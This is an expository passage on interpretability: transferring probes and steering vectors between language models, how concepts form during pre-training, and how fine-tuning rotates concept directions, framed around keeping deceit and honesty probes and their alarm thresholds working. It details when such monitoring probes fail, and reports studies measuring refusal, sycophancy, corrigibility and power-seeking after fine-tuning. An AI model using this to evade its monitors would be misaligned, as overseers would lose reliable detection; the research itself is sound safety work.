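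They also tested whether one predictor could use another's activations. They joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another, trained only small adapters to translate between the parts, and used the combined predictor to plan. In the maze, all six combinations succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials. In a harder task with a wall, four succeeded in 42% to 64% of trials. The other two, whose first half came from a vision network called MAE, succeeded in 2% and 0%.

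The MAE model was the weakest planner of the three in that task, and an adapter can't supply information that the first half never computed. Still, the joined models worked about half the time when MAE was the second half. A translation can work in one direction and fail in the other, which a symmetric similarity score can't show.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Similarity scores average over all kinds of inputs, but someone using a probe cares about one concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested single concepts in LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from different developers. It examined how well a concept can be read from the activation along a given direction, and how well adding that same direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour. The two main concepts were the truth of an answer and the sentiment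 of a review.

The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ is a natural candidate for both jobs. It is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. But activations also vary for unrelated reasons, such as topic, and a good probe avoids directions in which this variation is large. If the activations in each group are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$, the best linear probe points along $\Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu$.

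Suppose, in a two-dimensional toy case, that true and false statements differ on average by $(2, 1)$, and that the variance within each group is 16 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The average difference is larger on the first axis, but that axis is so noisy that the best probe points along $(2/16,\, 1/1) = (0.125, 1)$ and gives it little weight. With this probe, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one about 79% of the time, compared with 67% for a probe along the mean difference.

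For steering, the mean difference is the better direction if the model's behaviour depends on both axes, because a push along the probe's direction mostly leaves out the axis on which true and false statements differ more. The cosine between the two directions is 0.55, so a push along the probe moves the activation only 55% as far along the mean difference as a direct push of the same length.

Real models showed the same split. Sadeghi and Becker moved gradually from a probe-like direction to the mean difference, using

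$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives less weight to the covariance. They compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best truthfulness probes ranked a random true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time, but they changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

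The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, the best probe at first seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference, but it steered less well in all three models when the team used the same text for reading and steering.

### Moving directions between model families

Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through two models and fitted a linear map between their activations, so that a concept's direction in one model could be transferred to the other. They fitted the map without labelled examples of the concept. Probes and steering directions have to be transferred differently.

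Suppose that model B has the same activations as model A, except that the first coordinate is ten times as large. A steering direction is added to the activations, so it has to scale with them, and $(1, 1)$ in A becomes $(10, 1)$ in B. A probe computes a score from the activations, so to keep the score the same, its first weight has to shrink by the same factor, from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.1, 1)$. The activation $(3, 2)$ in A, which is $(30, 2)$ in B, then scores 5 in both models. Converting the probe as if it were a steering direction would give a score of 302 in B. In general, a steering direction is converted with the map from A to B, and a probe with the transpose of the map from B to A.

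Three models give six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts gives twelve cases. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance accuracy in ranking examples. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. For a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a question correctly, transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the accuracy and transferred mean differences kept 30% to 79% of the steering effect.

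The gap between probes and steering is less certain than the count suggests. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and all twelve involve the same three models. The probes were so accurate to begin with that even a clear loss looks small on a ranking scale. On a scale that corrects for this, they kept 65% to 79% of their performance, which was still more than steering kept in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so poor mapping may account for some of the lost steering effect. A developer can expect a transferred steering direction to lose more than a transferred probe, but can't predict how much more from these results.

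### Similar structure and what it refers to

Even if two networks agreed on every neighbour and every distance, their activations would not necessarily be about the same things in the world, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a creature sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. A record of what activates the state fits both readings.

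A second network with the same structure doesn't help, because it may respond to the same horses. Calibration doesn't help either, because it removes accidental agreement between networks but can't distinguish two properties that occur together in the data. If honest statements in the training text nearly always sound honest, both networks could group statements by how honest they sound rather than by whether they are honest, and each statement would have the same neighbours in both networks.

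*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that Huh and colleagues define their idealised reality through a probability distribution over events. A distribution is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it. This objection seems less serious than Landau and Keren's, because Huh and colleagues do describe something a network could reach, namely activations whose inner products match the PMI of the events. Landau and Keren's objection applies even to a network that reached it.

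The best reply appeals to how the state is used. On the teleosemantic view of Ruth Millikan and others, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If a creature has the state because the rest of the creature uses it to deal with dogs, then activating it in response to a horse is an error. Classical versions derive functions from evolutionary history, which language models lack. Landau and Keren point to Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and a record of stable success can also supply functions. Training could then give a network's states their content.

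Anyone who gives this reply has to concede that similarity scores are the wrong evidence. To find out what a state is for, a researcher has to trace which later parts of the network use it and see what goes wrong when she changes it. The reply is also compatible with a weaker claim about convergence, that capable models come to share useful statistical structure. That is enough for moving a probe from one model to another. But if the probe's labelled examples never separated honest statements from honest-sounding ones, the probe will have the same ambiguity in the new model.

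### What to fit again in a larger model

The labelled examples transfer best to the larger model because they are texts and don't depend on either network's representations. An owner who still has them can run them through the larger model and fit a new probe and a new mean difference there. This is safer than transferring the old directions, and measuring what that transfer lost would be hard without labels anyway.

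If the owner has only the old probe, a map fitted on neutral text gives him a decent starting point. He still needs to recheck the alarm threshold, because the transfer results measure only how well a probe ranks examples, and a probe can rank them perfectly even when every score has shifted past the threshold. Any rule based on distance, such as flagging all activations within a certain radius of a known lie, has to be set again. A rule based on neighbours is more likely to still work, but a score of 0.16 is far too low to rely on. Two language models probably share more neighbours than a language model and a vision model do, and the owner can count the shared neighbours on his own texts before trusting such a rule. He should refit steering directions in the new model and judge them by how they change its behaviour.

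None of this evidence covers a large jump in capability. The three models in the transfer study have 8 to 12 billion parameters. Sadeghi and Becker do cite Chen and colleagues, who moved probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family, but a successor might differ in training as well as size.

A transferred probe is also limited to the distinctions the old model represented, because it estimates what the old model's activation would have been and scores that estimate. If the larger model separates two kinds of deceit that the smaller one lumped together, the probe can't use that distinction.

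## How concepts divide and merge during pre-training

Language models form their concepts largely during pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Because the weights change at every step, if a latent disappears between two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training), the network may really have lost the concept. Nobody can derive what a large model will learn and when, but researchers have done so for a much simpler kind of network.

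### Four living things and seven properties

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the case of a deep linear network. It has two layers of weights, with no step like ReLU between them. It takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as the ability to fly:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here $x$ identifies the item, $h = W_1 x$ is the hidden activation, and $W_2$ turns that activation into predictions. A single matrix could compute anything these two can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

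Their own example has four items and five properties. A variant with seven makes the arithmetic cleaner:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition splits a table like this into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. These counts give the squares of the singular values:

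- what all four have in common: $3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7$
- animals against plants: $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$
- canary against salmon: $3 - 2 = 1$
- oak against rose: $3 - 2 = 1$

The singular values themselves are therefore about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

### Why the broad distinction comes first

Saxe and colleagues assume that the network starts with small random weights and that the inputs are uncorrelated. The modes then grow without disturbing one another. If $a$ is the strength that a mode has reached so far, it changes at the rate

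$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Each layer learns from errors that reach it through the other layer, so a mode that is weak in both grows very slowly. It speeds up as it gets stronger and levels off at $s$. From a small starting strength $\epsilon$, this takes a time of about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the network takes $3.0\tau$ to learn what all four items share, $4.3\tau$ to separate animals from plants, and $6.9\tau$ to separate canary from salmon. These times are roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns the difference between the kingdoms before the difference between the two animals. Without the factor of $2a$, a network with one layer of weights takes $\tau \ln(s/\epsilon)$ to learn each mode. The same three modes take $7.9\tau$, $7.5\tau$ and $6.9\tau$, so this network learns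 them at about the same time.

The order has an odd side effect. The following table gives the network's prediction for "flies" after each stage:

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a while during training, the network gives salmon an even chance of flying, though no salmon in its data flew. Saxe and colleagues saw the same kind of error rise and fall in their own version of the network, and compared it to children saying that worms have bones. Training reduces the network's total error as fast as possible, which temporarily makes a few individual predictions worse.

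Until the last stage, the canary and the salmon have practically the same activation, so no probe could tell them apart. The network then adds a new axis that separates them, while the axis that separates animals from plants keeps its direction. In this theory modes only grow, so dividing a concept never destroys it, and a pointer to "animal" from the second stage would still work at the end.

### A label that stays too broad

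A pointer to "canary" from the second stage would not do as well. Suppose someone teaches the network a new fact about the canary, say that it is a protected species, by adjusting only the output weights for that fact. The network then applies the fact to another item $j$ with strength

$$\frac{h_j \cdot h_{\text{canary}}}{\lVert h_{\text{canary}} \rVert^2}$$

When the network has learned only what all four items share, the strength is 1 for every item. Once it has separated animals from plants, the strength is still 1 for the salmon but only 0.21 for the oak. At the end of training, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Saxe and colleagues use this formula to explain why children apply a new fact to fewer things as they get older.

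Those figures are for a fact taught from scratch at each stage. If the teacher sets the weights at the second stage and then freezes them, they have no component along the axis that later separates the canary from the salmon. The network will keep labelling the salmon as protected as strongly as it does the canary, however well it learns to tell them apart. A developer who fits an honesty probe before the network distinguishes honest statements from polite ones would have the same problem.

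### What the linear network leaves out

Saxe and colleagues say that their model captures very little of how people use meaning. A linear network can't make the meaning of one input depend on another, which language models do a great deal, and it can't work out causes or keep track of who did what to whom.

Broad categories also don't come first by necessity. The order depends only on the singular values, and the team constructed data in which the narrower categories have the larger ones. Some categories never form at all. For a category hidden in otherwise random data, the team derived a coherence score

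$$C = \text{SNR} \times \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

for a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ typical properties, among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in total. SNR measures how much more often the typical properties occur inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing of the category if $C$ is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network learns it. One with 30 of each scores 0.71, so it doesn't. If anything similar holds for language models, some concepts may lack a latent because the network never formed them.

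*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the theory to text. Its table records which words ever follow which contexts in the training data, instead of properties, with each column's average subtracted. The paper shows that, with a squared-error loss, the time to learn a mode is again inversely proportional to its singular value. Language models normally train with cross-entropy loss instead, for which the paper gives experiments but no proof of the timing. The theory also assumes that each context's activation can take any value, and it needs at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, which is far more than real models have.

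The order was tested by training a two-layer transformer, a small version of the usual language-model design, on sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is", followed by the name of an animal or plant. By its 20th pass through the data, the model predicted animals and plants in the right places. Finer classes, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, appeared between the 40th and 200th passes. This agrees with the linear theory, although the sentences were built around a tidy hierarchy.

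In samples of ordinary text from children's stories and Wikipedia, people usually couldn't interpret single modes, but combinations were easier to interpret. Words with the same pattern of positive and negative signs on the five to seven strongest modes formed groups such as past-tense verbs, months or proper names. A concept that people would recognise may therefore be a region defined by several modes, in which case the network has fully learned the concept only once it has learned the last of them.

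### From tokens to categories

To see what happens in larger models, researchers need checkpoints saved during training, which few developers publish. Most researchers use Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. Each model is pre-trained for 143,000 steps on about 286 billion tokens, or 2 million per step.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, which fits a sparse autoencoder to the first checkpoint, then initializes the autoencoder for each later checkpoint from the previous one. Activations change little between checkpoints, so each later autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the usual training, and each latent keeps its index. The main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

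Some latents respond to a single token, such as "century". These exist even at the first checkpoint, when the weights are still random. A random network already gives each token its own vector, so the activations for "century" start out close together. Other latents respond to a concept and take shape gradually. One, for user authentication, is active both on the word "authentication" and on "getRole()" in program code. Xu and colleagues distinguish a warm-up phase, in which everything except the token latents looks like noise, an emergent phase, in which concepts form, and a convergent phase, in which both kinds of latent settle.

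The team followed 256 randomly chosen latents and sorted them by whether and how their meaning changed. In maintaining, a latent kept responding to the same token throughout. In shifting, it moved from one token to a different token or to a broader concept. In grouping, a latent that began as noise came to respond to one token or to a set of related ones. Shifting is the hardest to interpret because the autoencoder trains again at every checkpoint, so a latent can move to a new feature even though the network still has the old one.

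A second measurement relies less on the dictionary. For each latent, the team took the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint, went back to the earlier checkpoints, and compared the network's activations on those inputs:

$$M(t) = \text{average similarity among the 25} - \text{average similarity among random inputs}$$

$M$ was usually high from the start for single-token latents, while for concepts it started low, rose gradually and levelled off. The rise alone proves little, because the team chose inputs that were alike at the end of training. But it chose them the same way for both kinds of latent, so the difference between the two probably comes from the network.

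### Which latents the network relies on

A latent can exist at a checkpoint without affecting what the model does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured the effect directly. They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time. A crosscoder computes one set of latent activities $f$ from all three checkpoints' activations together, and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate decoder:

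$$\hat{x}_c = W_c\, f + b_c$$

Each latent thus has a single activity on each input but three directions, one per checkpoint.

The test task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. For each latent, the team estimated how far the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the latent were off. This drop is the latent's indirect effect (IE). They then divided the drop at each checkpoint by the total over all three:

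$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

A latent with drops of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 would score 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75. The table gives the scores of some latents from Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
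| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied heavily on fragments and single words, and later it relied more on grammatical categories. Its accuracy on the task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion and then stayed level. The latents behind that accuracy kept changing during the plateau, which a developer watching only the test score would not have seen.

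The scores are shares, so 0.99 for prepositions means that almost all of that latent's effect comes late, not that the effect is large. The team estimated the drops from gradients instead of switching every latent off, and named the latents by hand. The crosscoder gives each latent the same activity for every checkpoint, so a latent can't start with "woman" and grow to cover all nouns for people. If the network's concept broadened that way, the crosscoder would show one latent fading and another taking over, so Bayazit and colleagues can't tell whether a concept grew or a new one replaced it.

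They found a similar change in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. After 6 billion training tokens, one important latent detected only English main verbs, and most multilingual latents responded to punctuation. Later, important latents included one for words meaning "boss" ("chief", "jefe" and "chefe") and one for relative pronouns in five languages.

The merging was uneven and incomplete. The team counted how many of the ten most important latents each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the others, and most of those Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets. The team suggests that Hindi and Arabic overlap less because their agreement rules are more complex.

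### Directions that keep turning

A fixed probe depends on both whether the network has a concept and where that concept lies in activation space. Xu and colleagues compared each latent's direction at every checkpoint with its final direction, and found that many latents kept changing direction after their meaning had settled. The cosine similarity started low, rose quickly as concepts formed, and levelled off at high values only late in training.

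Retraining the autoencoder could account for some of that movement. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fitting one crosscoder per model to 32 checkpoints at once, for Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They measured how strongly a latent is present at a checkpoint by the length of its direction there, and checked this measure against linear probes.

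Many latents were present in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, a typical latent's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. The directions then turned gradually, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000. The near-right angle may overstate the change, because a latent that barely exists before step 1,000 has no meaningful direction there. Either way, a pointer from before step 1,000 would be useless afterwards.

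Once formed, most latents were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Twenty of those checkpoints came from before step 10,000, and a latent that forms at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21, or 66%. So most latents probably lasted until close to the end of training.

More complex concepts tended to peak later. A language model rated 100 latents for complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each latent peaked, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Latents with known functions showed a clearer pattern in Pythia-6.9B. Those that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Latents that depend on the wider context formed over the same period.

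### The output layer reorganises early

The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation $h$ by the output layer, or readout. This matrix has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score is

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

The readout is also learning, so a model's answers can improve because its activations got better or because its readout did. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) separated the two by fitting a crosscoder to the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints and measuring six kinds of change, such as how far its directions turned.

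In all three Pythia models studied, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through pre-training). In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe, the change peaked 1% to 3% of the way through, but the peak didn't clearly exceed what chance could produce ($p = 0.12$).

The rows also acquired meaning early. The team tested 35 broad categories, such as animal nouns, from WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words by meaning. In Pythia-160M, a probe's median accuracy in recognising a category from the rows rose from 50% (chance) to 87%. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000.

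The activations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the readout could use that information reliably. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranked "is" above "are". When the team decoded the same activation with the readout from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choices between verb forms were still at chance. Readouts from intermediate checkpoints did no better on those activations.

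This lag depends partly on an ordinary training setting, the speed at which the readout learns. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in this setting. Each fourfold increase halved the number of steps before the typical readout feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and the gap between probe and output also closed sooner. The final losses were nearly equal. The team trained each model only once, and the readout makes up a much larger part of these models than of bigger ones. Still, the point in training when a concept first appears in a model's answers can be a poor guide to when the network learned it.

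### Dividing and merging at once

The linear network first separates living things into kingdoms, then into species. In Pythia and BLOOM, broader detectors replace those for single words and single languages. Much of the difference between these seemingly opposite processes comes from where the networks start.

The linear network begins with tiny weights, so all its items start out with nearly identical representations and learning can only pull them apart. A language model begins with a different random vector for each token, so "canary" is no closer to "salmon" than to "oak". To learn the difference between animals and plants, it has to bring the two animals together as well as separate them from the plants. In the seven-property example, the cosine similarity between the canary and the salmon falls from 1 to 0.37 over training, which a researcher would describe as division. If the network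 had started from unrelated random vectors and reached the same arrangement, the similarity would have risen from about 0 to 0.37, and a researcher would describe that as merging.

(The second network might not reach exactly the same arrangement. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with large random starting weights can learn the same task and still end up with different similarities between items.)

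Merging across languages needs another explanation. Words of one language mostly follow other words of the same language, so the difference between languages probably has large singular values and appears early in training. Concepts like "verb" and "boss" cut across languages, much as male and female cut across species in an example from Saxe and colleagues. A network can learn such concepts without losing the distinction between languages. BLOOM evidently still distinguishes English from French, since it would otherwise mix them when generating text. So an English-only latent may become less important while the information it carried stays in the activations.

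In the theory's usual examples, networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, but Pythia-1B relied on "-ans" before it relied on prepositions. Strictly, the theory predicts that networks first learn whatever explains most of the data, and a common word ending may well explain more than a grammatical category at that point. Many grammatical categories also depend on context, which the linear network can't handle. The early WordNet categories slightly favour the broad-first view, but they all come from one level of the hierarchy. A proper test would fit probes for animals, birds and canaries at every checkpoint of a large model and see which succeeds first. Until then, it seems most likely that the two patterns mainly describe different things, and that real models follow the coarse-to-fine order only roughly.

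Division and merging pose different risks to a goal tied to a concept. When a concept divides, a pointer to the old one still works but may cover more than the person who set the goal now wants, as with the protected salmon. When narrow concepts merge, a pointer to one of them may still fire correctly even though the network has stopped using it. That could be acceptable for monitoring, but pushing on the old direction to change the model's behaviour might have no effect.

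### When to fix a pointer

The Pythia studies all use the same training steps, so their results can be placed on one timeline. Step 1,000 corresponds to 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of pre-training. Around that point, most latents begin to form, their directions change sharply and the readout reorganises. Pythia-1B relied on the word fragments at 1 billion tokens, or about step 500, before most of these changes. Fixing a pointer that early makes no sense, even if a probe already scores well.

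After that, the risk depends on how much further the concept's direction turns. In a simple case, a probe's score averages 0 on inputs without the concept and 3 on inputs with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An alarm that triggers at 1.5 misses about 7% of the true cases. If the concept's direction then turns until its cosine with the probe is 0.7, the average for true cases drops to 2.1 and the alarm misses 27%. At a cosine of 0.1, close to a right angle, it misses 88%. After a gradual turn like the one after step 1,000, a probe can therefore still score well on a ranking test while its alarm misses four times as many cases as before.

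No single training step is safe for fitting probes for every concept. A probe for plural nouns might be fairly safe after a few thousand steps. Deceit probably depends on wide context, and Ge and colleagues found that context-sensitive latents mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so a deceit probe from step 5,000 might be tracking some simpler property that the network later separates from deceit. This is an extrapolation from latents with much simpler functions.

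The owner can't tell from the model's test scores when to fix the pointer either. In Pythia-6.9B, activations contained subject number before the answers showed it, and in Pythia-1B, the latents behind the answers kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. A better check is to keep a fixed set of labelled texts, fit a new probe at each checkpoint, and count how often the new probe and the previous one disagree. The set needs close neighbours of the concept, such as salmon if the concept is canary, because an early probe will be wrong about those cases. Once several probes in a row agree on them, the owner can fix the pointer for the rest of pre-training, though fine-tuning may still move the concept.

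## What fine-tuning does to concept directions

After pre-training, a language model can only continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to turn it into an assistant or improve it at a particular job. They may fine-tune the same model many times, and each round can break a probe that worked before. Researchers call the cause "drift", a word they use for at least four different changes.

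### Four kinds of drift

In a hypothetical layer with two dimensions, activations before fine-tuning average $(5, 1)$ on true statements and $(5, -1)$ on false ones. The concept direction, from the false average to the true one, is $(0, 2)$. A probe classifies a statement as true if the second coordinate of its activation is above 0.

Fine-tuning can move the whole cloud of activations. If everything moves up by 2, false statements end up at $(5, 1)$ and the probe calls every statement true, although the concept direction is the same as before. The usual measure compares the activations on the same text $x$ before and after training:

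$$\text{drift} = 1 - \text{average of } \cos\big(h_{\text{before}}(x),\, h_{\text{after}}(x)\big)$$

The concept direction can also rotate. If true statements move to $(6, 0)$ and false ones to $(4, 0)$, they differ only on the first axis. The probe reads only the second axis, so it outputs 0 for both. The cosine between the old and new directions measures the rotation.

The network may come to distinguish true from false less sharply, so that the two groups move closer together. A simple measure is the separation ratio, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages:

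$$\frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

A low ratio makes the groups harder to tell apart only if the spread within each group stays about the same, so researchers should also check how well a probe ranks the examples.

Finally, fine-tuning can change how much a concept influences the model's behaviour without changing any activations at this layer, because later layers can come to use the concept differently. To measure this, a researcher has to steer the model along the concept's direction both before and after fine-tuning and compare the effects.

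The table treats each group as a single statement at its average:

| Change | True | False | Cloud drift | Cosine of directions | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud moves | $(5, 3)$ | $(5, 1)$ | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction rotates | $(6, 0)$ | $(4, 0)$ | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Groups move closer | $(5, 0.5)$ | $(5, -0.5)$ | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Influence changes | $(5, 1)$ | $(5, -1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

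When the direction rotates by 90 degrees, the old probe is useless, but the separation ratio is 1 and the cloud drift is only 0.02. The drift is small because both groups have a large first coordinate, which hardly changes.

Even for the cloud of activations as a whole, the amount of drift found depends heavily on the measure. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared 23 pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions. One measure ranked all pairs of texts by the distance between their activations and checked how far the two models' rankings disagreed. It gave an average drift of 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for a measure based on CKA. For the Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%. Neither measure can detect a rotation of the whole cloud, even though such a rotation can make a fixed probe fail.

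### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

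Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared the two methods on four Qwen and Llama models that had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had already been through alignment training. The team trained them further on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 aspects of alignment, such as refusing harmful requests and accepting correction. The training tasks were unrelated to these aspects, so any change was a side effect.

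Supervised fine-tuning moved the alignment scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, compared with 1.53 for GRPO. A statistical test showed a clear shift in 18 of 60 combinations of model and score after supervised fine-tuning, but in only three after GRPO, all of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning were beneficial about as often as they were harmful.

The team then looked for matching changes in the activations. They tested seven concepts:

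- refusal
- sycophancy, or agreeing with users whatever the facts
- stereotypes
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown
- self-awareness
- power-seeking
- coordination with other AI systems

One study collected examples with and without each of seven concepts and recorded the activations at the layer that best separated the two groups. Supervised fine-tuning shifted several of the concept directions and brought the two groups of activations closer together, notably for refusal and power-seeking, while stereotypes and coordination changed little. GRPO largely preserved the separation for all seven concepts.

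Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions reduced the damage from supervised fine-tuning. In the two models the team tested, the average change in alignment scores fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty. In one of those models, the separation ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with a stronger one.

Changes in separation also correlated with changes in behaviour, at 0.57 for coordination, 0.81 for refusal and −0.95 for power-seeking. All seven correlations were statistically significant, but the confidence intervals imply only about 20 data points per concept. If the GRPO models barely changed on either measure and the supervised ones changed more, this difference alone could produce much of the correlation. The correlation would be more convincing if it also held among models trained with the same method.

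The negative signs for power-seeking and sycophancy are also hard to explain. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the behaviour scores may run the opposite way, which is possible. They also suggest that these directions may encode the absence of the behaviour, but that can't explain the signs, because swapping the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged. Whatever the explanation, a developer can't tell from a fall in the separation ratio whether the model's behaviour got better or worse.

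The training settings probably account for part of the gap between the methods. The supervised runs had peak learning rates two to four times as high as those of the GRPO runs and took more than twice as many steps. GRPO also included a small penalty for departing from the original model. But GRPO might disturb a model less even with equal settings, because it trains the model on answers the model already tends to write, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from another source.

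### A direction that GRPO rotated

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) seems to contradict this result. The study compared Qwen3 0.6B, a smaller model, with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems. The concept was the difference between prompts that call for reasoning and those that call for recalling a fact. Nabi measured it with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, chosen to be similar in length.

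The cosine similarity between the concept directions before and after GRPO averaged only 0.45 across the model's 28 layers. It was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered after that. The cloud as a whole also moved, with a drift of 0.01 at the first layer and 0.51 at the last. Even so, probes fitted before and after GRPO both ranked the two kinds of prompt perfectly. The model had kept the distinction but encoded it along a different direction.

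Nabi fitted a separate probe to each version, so the perfect scores don't measure how well the old probe would work on the new model. In the alarm example from the discussion of pre-training, a cosine of 0.45 would raise the share of missed cases from 7% to 56%. But the old direction would still carry some information. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so even a cosine of 0.17 is probably well above chance.

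The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. The separation ratio can't detect a rotation, as the toy example shows, and the cosine can't detect groups moving closer together. GRPO could have rotated every direction that Elcock and colleagues studied without changing their results. They could easily compute the cosines from the group averages they already had from before and after training.

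The choice of layers matters less. Nabi reported every layer, while the larger study used one layer for each concept and model, chosen for how well it separated the examples. If those were mostly early layers, the larger study may have had little rotation to find. But averaging over layers can't explain why the cosines in Nabi's middle layers are so low.

The models and their training probably explain some of the difference too. Nabi started from a base model, which may have had more to learn from GRPO than a finished assistant would. Its GRPO training also used one of the two kinds of prompt that define the concept, so this direction was likely to change. Nobody knows what learning rate or penalty the public version's trainer used. It is unclear how much the direction represents reasoning, because a classifier that used only the prompts' words ranked the prompts almost perfectly.

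Rotating a concept's direction during fine-tuning doesn't necessarily affect a goal the network has learned that depends on the concept, because later layers can adjust to the new direction during the same training. A probe that researchers trained before fine-tuning doesn't adjust, so stable behaviour is no evidence that the probe still works.

### Drift near newly learned facts

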